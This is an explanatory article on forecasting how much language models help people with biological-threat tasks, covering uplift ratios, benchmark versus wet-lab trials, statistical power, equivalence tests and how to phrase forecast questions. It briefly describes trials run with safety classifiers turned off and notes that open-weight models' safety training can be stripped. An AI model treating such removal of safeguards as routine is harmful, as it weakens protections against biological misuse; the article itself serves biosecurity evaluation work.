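# Forecasting how much help language models will give with biological threats as the models improve

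## What biological uplift is and why it has to be forecast

Biological uplift is how much more a person can do on a biological task with a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) than the same kind of person could do with other tools, such as a search engine. Most interest in it comes from worry about weapons. Producing a dangerous biological agent takes skills that few people have, and a model that could guide an untrained person through the difficult parts would enlarge that group. AI developers address this worry in their safety policies. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, quote OpenAI's commitment to track whether its models provide "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices creating biological threats, and a similar one from Anthropic. Developers also set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which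 they say they will apply stronger safeguards, and evidence about uplift helps them judge whether a model has reached one.

Organizations use the word "uplift" in different senses, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects. RAND, an American policy institute, counts any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute uses the word for the help that bad actors might get with harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and has used it to mean the improvement of one model version over another. That last sense doesn't involve people, so when a developer's document uses it, the reported uplift is not evidence of what anyone can do with the model.

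### Uplift and test scores

Bicycle repair gives a harmless example of uplift. A hundred people who have never repaired a bicycle each get one with badly set gears and an afternoon to fix it. Fifty may use only the web, and the other fifty may use the web and a chatbot. If 20 people in the web group and 30 in the chatbot group succeed, the success rates are 40% and 60%. The chatbot's uplift is then 20 percentage points, or 1.5 as a ratio.

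Suppose the chatbot scores 95% on a written exam in bicycle mechanics. Nobody could work out the 1.5 from that score, because some of the fifty will have asked the wrong question, some will have misread a good answer, and some will have understood everything but still not felt when the cable was tight enough.

Vaccaro and colleagues write the ratio as U = HAI / H, where HAI is the performance of people with the model and H is the performance of people without it. A value of 1 means the model has no effect, and one earlier trial in their table has a value below that, at 0.94. If nobody succeeds without the model, H is zero and the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a warning sign of a wholly new capability. The ratio is also unstable when H is small. If one person in fifty succeeds without the model and three in fifty succeed with it, U is 3 because of a difference of only two people.

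A model's score can overstate or understate how much the model helps a person. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had biology novices work through eight sets of computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). But the models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so the novices' answers did not reflect everything the models could do. Zhang and colleagues point out that a score can also understate the gain, because a test that asks each question once may miss what a person gets out of hours of back-and-forth with several models.

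For this reason Vaccaro and colleagues ask for three conditions in every study: people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. The model-alone condition also reveals cases where the person only passed on the model's output.

### Three kinds of evidence

The easiest evidence to get comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers can use to score a new model soon after they get access to it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the leading model scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems that come up in specialised laboratory work. Virologists answering within their own areas scored 22.1%. These scores don't show that the model can make a novice as capable as a virologist, because experts wrote the questions in experts' language, and a novice may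 not know what to ask or notice when the answer is wrong.

Other researchers have participants write plans for a harmful project, which experts then grade. Nobody handles any biological material. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study of this type with three groups. One group planned with an ordinary search engine on the first day and revised the plan with a model on the second. Another used only the search engine, and the third had the model from the start. This design separates the model's help in writing a new plan from its help in improving an existing one. The graders, who did not know which group had written each plan, scored accuracy and completeness and estimated the chance that each step would succeed. These estimates are expert opinions based on the written plans, and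 nobody tests them by carrying out the plans because that would be dangerous.

Some trials take place in a wet lab, where people handle biological material, rather than on a computer (*in silico*). *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest so far, with 153 participants who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they attended 39 four-hour sessions and attempted five tasks that together model the laboratory work of producing a virus. They got safety training but no technical instruction, and they had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The trial found no statistically significant difference between the groups in completing the core tasks. Evidence of this kind comes closest to the ability people worry about because it includes tacit knowledge, the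 practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. However, the tasks were stand-ins, and the organisers supplied the laboratory.

These types of study measure different things, and Chan and colleagues warn against comparing their estimates directly. So the estimate of 4.16 from the computer tasks doesn't contradict the laboratory result.

### Control groups and random assignment

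To measure uplift, a study needs a control group, whose participants do the same task under the same conditions but without the thing being tested. In the bicycle example, the web group is the control. Without it, we would know that 60% of people with a chatbot fixed the gears, but not that 40% can do so without one. The measured uplift also depends on what the control group may use. Hong and colleagues gave theirs the open internet, including video sites, but blocked language models on the devices and on the network.

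The groups must also be alike to begin with. If participants could choose their group, the more skilled and motivated ones might all pick the chatbot, and the results would overstate its effect. Random assignment ensures that the groups differ in skill and motivation only by chance, which statisticians can account for. In Hong and colleagues' trial, an independent statistician used a tamper-evident procedure to assign 77 people to the model group and 76 to the control group. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed them across the groups so that the staff assessing them could not tell whose work they had. Four people in the control group later admitted to occasionally using AI tools for study assistance, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

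*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which grew out of an attempt to run volunteers through a test protocol, argues that formal hypothesis testing makes little sense for uplift studies and that researchers should instead describe how a model changes what people do. That advice seems only partly right for forecasting. Forecasters need a record of where people got stuck to guess what a better model would change, but they also need a control group's success rate as a baseline.

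### Why measurement comes too late

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers keep the model version fixed throughout a study, and that readers treat the finding as information about that one combination of model, task and people. This limitation matters because models change quickly.

Hong and colleagues' trial began on 26 June 2025 with the models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, and participants had access to it for the last twelve of the 39 sessions. They had access to Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. The trial ended on 22 August, and the paper came out 180 days later, on 18 February 2026.

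A single benchmark may not show how far models improved over those 180 days, because it stops telling them apart once they score close to 100%. To avoid this problem, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale, its Capabilities Index. A statistical model uses the overlapping results to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how able each model is. A model needs at least four benchmark results to get a score. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon that the evaluation group METR measures. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time.

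GPT-5 held the record when the trial ended. In Epoch AI's 2026 table, six models beat the standing record before the paper appeared.

| Model | Released | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (record when the trial ended) | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 153.75 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.72 |
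| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 155.55 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.85 |

Six records is a generous count, because the models came out on only four dates and counting at most one record per day gives four. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's interval for GPT-5, from 147.33 to 156.34, includes the scores of all six of its successors, and GPT-5 Pro's half-point lead could easily be noise. The overall rise of 5.85 points is harder to dismiss. On Epoch's rough conversion, it equals a bit more than one doubling of the time horizon. The rise is 8.75 points when measured from o3, the highest scorer on the index among the models that participants had on the first day.

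The index shows that the models people could use in February 2026 were no longer the ones in the trial. This does not show that biological uplift grew, because the index measures general capability, and Epoch says a highly specialised model can get a low score while being very good in its own field.

Those six months were typical. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top model on the index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, while the laboratory work alone took eight. Epoch AI also finds that the best score has risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem on a smaller scale when Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through their data collection. Only 11% of participants ended up using it.

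Researchers could probably shorten the wait between the last session and the paper, and a developer that supports a trial may be able to see results early. The weeks of laboratory work are harder to cut. Hong and colleagues suggest that future trials may need larger pilot studies or longer periods of work, because so few participants finished the core tasks. Better trials may therefore take longer, and their cost is a further concern.

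When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safeguards, it said that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly. It can therefore no longer argue strongly from those tests that the risk is low, but passing them isn't enough to show that the risk is high either. The company had supported a wet-lab trial to get better evidence, but found the results ambiguous, especially because stronger models are available by the time such a study is complete.

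A trial measures one set of models, but people want to use the result to make decisions about the next set, such as which safeguards a new model should have at release or whether it has crossed a threshold. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that a developer who insisted on repeating the full study too often would bring its own evaluations to a halt. Somebody therefore has to infer the new model's uplift from the old result, which is forecasting even if they don't state a probability.

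There are four main ways to forecast uplift. The first is to plot benchmark scores against time and extend the trend to future models. The second is to build a surrogate model, a statistical formula that predicts the result of an expensive human trial from cheap benchmark scores, as Vaccaro and colleagues propose. The third is to find where participants failed in past trials and judge which of those failures a newer model would prevent. The fourth is to ask specialists and superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments) for numerical estimates, as a companion study to Hong and colleagues' trial did.

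## Stating the forecast question: whose uplift, on what task, compared with what

All four methods need a question precise enough to have an answer. "Will the next model give more biological uplift?" is too vague, because the answer depends on who uses the model, what they try to do with it and what the control group has instead. For example, Vaccaro and colleagues list three published uplift ratios for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. The ratio is 2.1 in the model's own system card (the document a developer publishes with a release), for drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon. It is 1.5 in a later Anthropic trial with the same kind of task, and 1.32 in a trial about reconstructing a virus. A forecast that the next model would "beat 3.7 Sonnet" could have referred to any of these ratios.

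### Who uses the model

Researchers apply the word "novice" to very different people. Half of the participants in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial came from the biological sciences, and only 18% came from outside science and engineering. Gupta and colleagues required participants to have taken at least one college-level course in a subject such as microbiology or genetics, but excluded anyone who had finished a biology degree. Zhang and colleagues gave their written questions to ten people from fields like English and philosophy, but gave the coding tasks to 47 people with science backgrounds who could program. A forecast that uplift "for novices" will double could come true for one of these groups and fail for another.

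Developers' safety policies are no more consistent. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collects the descriptions of dangerous users in twelve developers' policies. Amazon's policy covers "a non-subject matter expert", and G42's covers someone with "only introductory biology experience". Anthropic's covers people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, for known weapons and expert-backed teams for novel ones. Microsoft's includes experts with doctorates. The policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe the user. Two developers could look at the same trial and disagree about whether the model had crossed a threshold because they had different users in mind.

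### Novices or experts

Most uplift trials have recruited novices, and some people who work on biosecurity think this is the wrong group to watch. They argue mainly that a better model can help an expert past one specific obstacle well before it can help a beginner through a whole project, because an expert knows what to ask and can spot a wrong answer. If governments and developers wait for a trial to show novice uplift, experts may already have had dangerous help for a long time. Past attackers also often had scientific training. People with graduate training ran the biological programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that later released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, and the FBI concluded that a senior biodefence researcher had sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

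The usual reply is that there are far more novices. Suppose that one person in a million would attempt a biological attack if they could. That makes 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among the roughly 200,000 Americans with biology doctorates. On these assumptions, an expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to produce the same number of successful attacks. Experts could have that large an advantage if novices almost always fail. If a novice's chance of success is 1 in 10,000, for example, an expert's chance only has to be 15%. The assumption that both groups contain the same share of would-be attackers is also a guess.

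Both arguments can be right, because the size of the group matters for estimating total risk, while timing matters for early warning. A forecast meant to give early warning should focus on experts. A little evidence suggests that experts gain more. OpenAI's 2024 trial, which Vaccaro and colleagues list with an overall ratio of 1.15, had 50 experts and 50 students answer questions about creating a biological threat. Access to the model raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but the effects were not statistically significant. In Anthropic's 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it, a ratio of about 1.7.

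Both of those trials used written work. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial that compares trained biologists with and without a model. One reason is that college students are more convenient to recruit, and *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* assumes that most such studies will use them. Experts also differ from each other much more than beginners do. A researcher with three years of laboratory work and a professor with twenty are both experts, and random assignment balances such people well only in large groups. A crossover trial would reduce this problem by comparing each expert's performance with and without the model. Each expert would do two tasks of similar difficulty, one with the model and one without, and half would start with the model. It is hard to find two tasks that are equally difficult but different enough that doing one doesn't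 teach people how to do the other.

### The task and the safeguards

Results vary by task, even among written tasks. In Vaccaro and colleagues' table, Claude Opus 4 has a ratio of 2.5 for drafting acquisition plans and 1.82 for reconstructing a virus. Results also depend on what the graders look for. Gupta and colleagues found that plans written with the model sometimes earned ratings equivalent to expert instruction, in biology as in other fields. But they confirmed material uplift, a significant improvement over public tools, only for radiological weapons. So in the same study, whether the model would give expert-level instructions in biology and whether it would give material uplift had different answers.

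The forecast question also needs to specify what counts as success. In Hong and colleagues' cell culture task, success meant keeping cells alive at a high rate through three consecutive rounds of growth. The intermediate milestone required only one round, at a lower survival rate. A model might help many people reach the milestone but few complete the task.

These tasks all stand in for something nobody may test directly. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking the stand-ins by rating tasks on 18 characteristics, such as complexity and the materials they require, and then measuring whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. Their worked example gives an 88% chance that a particular stand-in is valid, but they made up the parameters for illustration. Their thresholds are also inconsistent. In the main text they require an R² above 0.25, which means a correlation above 0.5,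 but in the appendix they accept a correlation of 0.25, which explains only about 6% of the variation. Until somebody runs these checks, a forecast about a stand-in task is best read as a forecast about that task only.

Safeguards can change the answer even if everything else stays the same. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous exchanges, so their trial measures what the models could do for someone who had got around the filters. A trial with the filters on would measure what an ordinary customer gets, and its result could fall from one generation to the next just because the filters improved. For open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, a trial without safeguards is more relevant. As Zhang points out, people can remove such a model's safety training, and the developer cannot recall the model.

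### Ratio or percentage points

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the uplift ratio U (performance with the model divided by performance without it) because it has no units, so researchers can compare studies that measure accuracy, speed or quality. But when performance is a success rate, the ratio has a ceiling. Nobody can succeed more than 100% of the time, so U cannot exceed 1 divided by the unaided success rate. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 6.6% of the control group completed the core laboratory sequence and 55.3% completed the cell culture task. The ceilings are very different:

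| Success rate without the model | Highest possible U | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 99 points |
| 6.6% (core sequence) | about 15 | 93.4 points |
| 20% | 5 | 80 points |
| 55.3% (cell culture) | about 1.8 | 44.7 points |

A prediction that the next model will double novices' success at cell culture can't come true, however good the model is, unless the control group does worse than last time. The ceiling on the ratio can also make a safety threshold impossible to reach. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest designing trials around the smallest effect of safety concern and give U ≥ 5 as an example, but even a perfect model couldn't reach that on a task that more than 20% of people complete unaided. Experts succeed more often without help, so their ratios have lower ceilings, and a small ratio for experts doesn't mean that the model matters less to them.

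The difference in percentage points avoids some of this. If a model raises success from 1% to 3%, U is 3 and the gain is 2 points. If it raises success from 50% to 90%, U is only 1.8 but the gain is 40 points. In 1,000 attempts, the first gain means 20 extra successes and the second means 400. But the difference can make important gains look small when success rates are very low. A rise from 0.1% to 1% is less than one point, yet it means ten times as many successes, which would matter a great deal if each one could cause a pandemic. A safer approach is to forecast both success rates and calculate the ratio and the difference from them.

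When nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues read this as a sign of a new capability, which is reasonable if the true unaided rate is zero, but a trial can't establish that. If none of 76 people succeed, the true rate could still be almost 4% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). Three successes in the model group would then make the ratio infinite but give very little evidence that the model helped. If nobody succeeds in either group, U is zero divided by zero, and the model may be useless or the task may be too hard to show its effect. A forecast question should therefore include a rule for zeros or use the difference in percentage points, which needs no such rule.

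### What the control group may use

A control group that has only a search engine gets less realistic every year, since anyone can now use free chatbots. But giving the control group chatbots changes what the trial measures. Suppose that 10% of novices complete a task with the web alone and 20% with this year's model, an uplift of 2. Next year a better model raises success to 30%, and the organisers let the control group use this year's model, so 20% of that group succeed. Measured uplift has fallen to 1.5, although more people than ever can complete the task. It would have risen to 3 if the control group had used the web alone.

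A forecast can legitimately compare a new model with web-only access or with last year's model. The first comparison measures how much language models have changed what people can do, and the second measures what one more release would add. Developers of open-weight models tend to care about the added risk of a release, because people can already download the older models.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that used Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available, as the baseline. The trial compared it with a pre-release version of Beam, Reflection's first open-weight model. Twenty people with no science background and at most an undergraduate education had five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam, ten used Kimi K3, and none worked without a model. They didn't know which model they had and could use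 no other tools. A specialist graded the plans against 14 weighted criteria.

The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but most of that gap comes from one Kimi user who scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. The other two scores were about 10 for a Kimi user and about 4 for a Beam user. Reflection acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant and covers only one virus, with no laboratory work. It sees a slight safety advantage for Beam in this setting, but says it can only conclude that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

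Even this cautious conclusion goes further than the trial's design allows. The zeros show that most of these novices could not write a workable plan with either model. But every group had a model, so the trial could not measure how much either one helped. The gap between the models is also hard to interpret, because Beam refuses more. On a benchmark of high-risk biology requests that a model should decline, Beam refused 64.6% and Kimi K3 at most 35.9%. They scored almost the same on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, at 52% and 50.5%. Refusals might therefore explain some of the gap in the trial, but with only three non-zero scores, the gap may be due to chance.

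Reflection relied partly on the trial in judging that Beam adds an immaterial amount of biological risk beyond what open models already pose. A series of such judgements can miss a large cumulative increase. If unaided success is 5% and each of five successive models multiplies the previous rate by 1.2, each increase looks small, but the fifth model brings success above 12%, about two and a half times the unaided rate. A forecaster can guard against this by keeping a web-only group in every trial and adding a third group that uses last year's model.

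### The horizontal axis

A forecast of growing uplift also needs a variable to measure the growth against. Safety teams and governments plan around dates, but a forecast for a given date combines a guess about how fast models will improve with a guess about how much an improvement helps people. If the forecast turns out wrong, it is hard to tell which guess was at fault.

Model generations are an uneven unit for forecasting because they come at irregular intervals and vary in size. On the virus reconstruction task in Vaccaro and colleagues' table, the uplift ratio rose by 0.50 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and by 0.15 from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5. Growth in uplift seems to be slowing per generation and slowing even more per month, since about three months separated the first two models and about six months separated the last two. Neither trend is very reliable, because Opus models are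 larger than Sonnet models and the table has no sample sizes for this task.

A capability index such as Epoch AI's avoids these uneven steps, and Vaccaro and colleagues' proposed regression uses benchmark scores the same way. But an index may underrate a specialised biology model, and the forecaster also has to forecast the index itself to get a date. It still seems the best axis for studying how uplift changes with capability. For a question that has to resolve on a particular day, a date works better, with the models' index scores recorded alongside it.

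### A question with a definite answer

With these choices made, a forecast question might read:

> In the first trial to begin in 2027 that repeats the core laboratory sequence of Hong and colleagues' 2025 trial, will the completion rate be at least 10 percentage points higher for novices with language models than for novices with only the internet?

The fine print would be as follows:

- **Participants:** people with no more than two weeks of hands-on laboratory experience, assigned at random, with at least 75 in each group.
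- **Task:** the same tasks, success criteria and eight weeks of work as in 2025. The people who assess the results do not know who had a model.
- **Model group:** the newest public models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on the first day, with safety classifiers off and no changes during the trial.
- **Control group:** the open internet, with all language models blocked, including AI answers in search results.
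- **Resolution:** the organisers' published counts decide the answer. Everyone assigned to a group counts, and people who drop out count as failures. The question resolves "yes" at 10 points or more and "no" below that. It is void if no qualifying trial publishes its results by the end of 2028.

If the control group again succeeds 6.6% of the time, the model group would have to succeed about 17% of the time for the answer to be "yes", a ratio of 2.5. With 75 people in each group, the standard error of the difference would be about five percentage points, so a forecaster has to allow for chance as well as for better models.

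## Reading a trial that found no significant uplift

A forecast about a 2027 trial has to start from the 2025 trial, in which Hong and colleagues reported no statistically significant difference between the groups. The trial's numbers don't support the conclusion that the models made no difference, or that the next models won't make one.

### The main result

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial to learn whether models' benchmark scores carry over to real laboratory work. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties.

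Of the participants, 81% were undergraduates and 84% scored ten or less out of 30 on a survey of laboratory experience. The main measure of success, which Hong and colleagues registered before anyone started work, was completing all three core tasks: keeping human cells growing, assembling pieces of DNA into two larger molecules, and producing a harmless virus that cannot multiply by itself. Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked.

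Four of the 77 people with models completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 people without (6.6%). The ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models that cut novices' success rate to about a quarter of what it would be without them, and with models that multiply it by about 2.6. The p-value of 0.759 means that if the models had no effect, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about 76% of the time.

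| Outcome | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| RNA quantification (extension) | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

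Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the direction of the main result means very little. Two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead. The main analysis also treats the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as having failed.

Hong and colleagues changed a few details of their plan. They switched to a statistical test suited to small counts, and after the trial they lowered the threshold for virus production because they had supplied only a small amount of material. They made both changes before they learned who was in which group, so they could not have chosen them to favour either group.

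### Signs of a smaller benefit

The models look better on most of the other measures. The researchers planned some of the analyses behind these measures before they saw the results by group, and added others later. The later ones deserve less trust, because people who have seen the data can unintentionally choose whichever analysis looks most interesting.

Success on each separate task was a planned outcome, and cell culture came closest to a significant difference, at 69% against 55% (p = 0.059). The researchers had also planned a supporting analysis of the 128 people who attended nearly every session. Among them, 51 of 64 people with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 40 of 64 without (p = 0.025). That is below the usual cut-off of 0.05, but I would not lean on it much if I were a forecaster

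This comparison includes only the people who stayed to the end. They may differ between the groups, and leaving out the rest loses some of the protection of random assignment. The comparison also covers just one of four separate tasks, which the researchers tested without correcting for the number of tests. A strict correction would require a p-value below 0.0125.

People with models also got through cell culture about six days faster on average, counting only the days of the trial (p = 0.02), and typically needed three attempts rather than four. This analysis was planned but exploratory. The researchers found no significant difference in speed on the other tasks.

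The researchers had also registered the partway milestones in advance. A larger share of people with models than without them reached the milestone in cell culture (75% against 65%), molecular cloning (29% against 24%) and RNA quantification (18% against 9%). In virus production, 13% of each group reached it.

In an analysis they describe as exploratory, Hong and colleagues tracked participants through 22 steps of the four main tasks. The model group was ahead at 21 of them, all but the final step of molecular cloning. (Active Site's own summary counts 16 of 17 steps, with the same exception.) This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people take the steps in order, and a group that gets a few more people started will tend to stay ahead at every later step. A regression on the furthest step each person reached gives a probability of 81% to 96%, depending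 on the task, that the models helped.

The pooled estimate is probably the most useful number for a forecaster, though the researchers produced it after the fact. It comes from a Bayesian model of all five tasks. The model assumes that effects are somewhat similar across tasks and that some people are better at laboratory work in general, so results from the other tasks can inform the estimate for a task with few successes. For a similar task outside the trial, the model predicts a ratio of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the ratio is above 1.

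For the core tasks, the same model gives a ratio of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). The observed ratio was below 1, but only nine people completed all the core tasks, so the estimate depends more on the results for the separate tasks. Other versions of the model gave similar pooled estimates. Still, five tasks provide little data for predicting a sixth, so a modest benefit is the best guess but has not been established.

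### What the trial could have detected

A trial's power is its chance of finding a significant difference when a difference of a given size exists. Hong and colleagues aimed for 90% power, assuming from pilot work that 18.8% of people without models and 40.4% of people with them would complete the core tasks. Both these rates and those expected by forecasters in the companion study were much higher than the trial found. Hong and colleagues also assumed that models would raise success in molecular cloning from 58.5% to 85.5% and barely change cell culture, but in the trial cell culture showed the largest gain and cloning showed none.

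Low success rates leave a trial with few successes to compare. Hong and colleagues calculate from the control group's actual success rate that they had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. These odds ratios correspond to success rates of about 12% and 17% in the group using models. So if the models had nearly doubled novices' success rate, the trial would have missed the effect almost two times out of three.

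A standard approximation gives the number of people a trial needs in each group:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ and p₁ are the success rates without and with the model. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.645, and z₂ is 0.842 for 80% power or 1.645 for 95% power. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% power requires 6.18 × 0.176 / 0.00433, or about 250, people per group. The figures below are calculated from this formula and are not trial results.

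| Success rate with models | Ratio | People per group for 80% power | People per group for 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2% | 1.4 | about 1,300 | about 2,270 |
| 13.2% | 2 | about 250 | about 440 |
| 19.7% | 3 | about 80 | about 140 |
| 32.9% | 5 | about 25 | about 45 |

With about 77 people per group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a rise only if it was from 6.6% to at least about 20%, roughly a tripling. The researchers' exact test is slightly more conservative than this approximation, so the rise needed was a little larger.

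Whether the trial was big enough therefore depends on how large an effect would be worrying. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% power, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. The trial had more than enough people to detect the fivefold increase they use as an example, but less than a fifth of the people it needed to detect a doubling.

Detecting a given relative improvement takes fewer participants when the task is easier. By the same calculation, the trial could detect a rise in the success rate for cell culture from 55% to about 74%, a ratio of only 1.3. The results for the separate tasks and steps are therefore more informative than the core result, even though completing the whole sequence is closer to what people worry about.

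The lack of power also makes it harder to tell whether some people gained more than others. Hong and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on biology experience, experience with language models or reasoning ability. But they could check this only for cell culture, and testing whether an effect differs between groups takes a much larger sample than testing whether it exists.

### Testing for the absence of an effect

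Vaccaro and colleagues argue that a non-significant result calls for an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter, whereas an ordinary test checks only whether they rule out an effect of zero. Before the trial, the researchers choose upper and lower margins, the largest effects in each direction that they would regard as unimportant. They then run two one-sided tests, one to check that the effect is below the upper margin and the other that it is above the lower margin. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the margins. For a safety question only the upper margin matters, because the concern is that a model makes novices better at producing viruses.

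Hong and colleagues did not set a margin, but their intervals show which margins the result would have met. The difference between the groups was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −9.9 to 6.9, which would meet a margin of ten points but not one of five. The interval for the ratio excludes a tripling but not a doubling. Choosing a margin now would not settle the matter, because people could pick ten points or five depending on whether they wanted to call the models safe.

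An equivalence test also needs a large trial. If models had no effect and 6.6% of people succeeded with or without one, a trial would need about 175 people per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of the success rate.

### A threshold set in advance

For Amazon's study of written attack plans, Gupta and colleagues used a framework with thresholds set in advance. Uplift is "material" if the model improves at least one of the graders' measures by at least 10% of the scale and the improvement is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Both conditions must hold for people who write a new plan with the model and for people who use it to revise an old one.

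To exceed the overall threshold, the model must meet other conditions besides material uplift. Experts must rate at least 10% of a sample of the model's instruction as equal to expert teaching, and more than 70% of the plans must involve technical instruction from the model. The graders' estimates of how often the plans would succeed must also exceed rates taken from real plots. In a database of 89 biological plots, 23 led to the use of an agent, which gives a threshold of 26% for delivering a weapon. None caused 100 or more casualties, so Gupta and colleagues used the four that caused at least ten to set a threshold of 4% for mass casualties.

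In biology, the model passed the two tests of instruction, at 19% and 96%. It did not show material uplift, and the scientific graders' estimates of the chances of success were below both thresholds, at 7% for delivery and 2.6% for mass casualties. A separate panel of terrorism and security specialists gave 25% and 19.6%, but the framework uses the lower of the two panels' figures. This makes some sense, because a plan can fail on either the science or the operation. On the security panel's figures, though, the plans would have easily exceeded the mass-casualty threshold.

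Fixing the rules beforehand stops researchers from adjusting them to suit the result, and it can prompt developers to act on that result. When the model exceeded the thresholds for radiological weapons, Amazon changed its training and filters and retested it. But the framework does not include an equivalence test, so a model can miss the threshold for material uplift either because its effect is small or because the study is too noisy to confirm a large one.

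Correcting for multiple tests makes the second outcome more likely. Gupta and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, for example, each would need a p-value below 0.0025. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that strict corrections like this can hide real risks, and recommend publishing both corrected and uncorrected values. To show that biological uplift was immaterial, the Amazon study would have needed confidence intervals that stayed below 10% of each scale.

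### The null results of 2024

Two earlier studies of written work also found no significant uplift. Gupta and colleagues report that OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 with experts and students found at most mild uplift, none of it significant after a Bonferroni correction. RAND randomly assigned 15 small teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from the summer of 2023. The two sets of plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64).

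Both studies could easily have missed a sizeable effect. If OpenAI divided its 50 experts evenly, it compared 25 who had the model with 25 who didn't. Even without a correction, a comparison of that size has 80% power only for a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, which means the average expert with the model would have to do better than about three-quarters of the experts without it. RAND could compare at most seven teams with eight. For the same power, it would need a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations, so the average plan written with a model would have to be better than about nine in ten of the others. These figures are again arithmetic, and somewhat optimistic for groups this small.

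The early laboratory studies were even smaller. In 2025, an Anthropic study with eight people found no evidence of uplift, and the results of a pilot with five people in each group favoured those using the model but were too few to be conclusive. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), also covered hands-on laboratory work. Hong and colleagues group that work with other studies that had ten or fewer participants, lasted only a short time, or both. Studies of that size can show that a novice with a model can do something, but they can't measure an average effect precisely enough to confirm or contradict the 153-person trial.

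### From the models of mid-2025 to later ones

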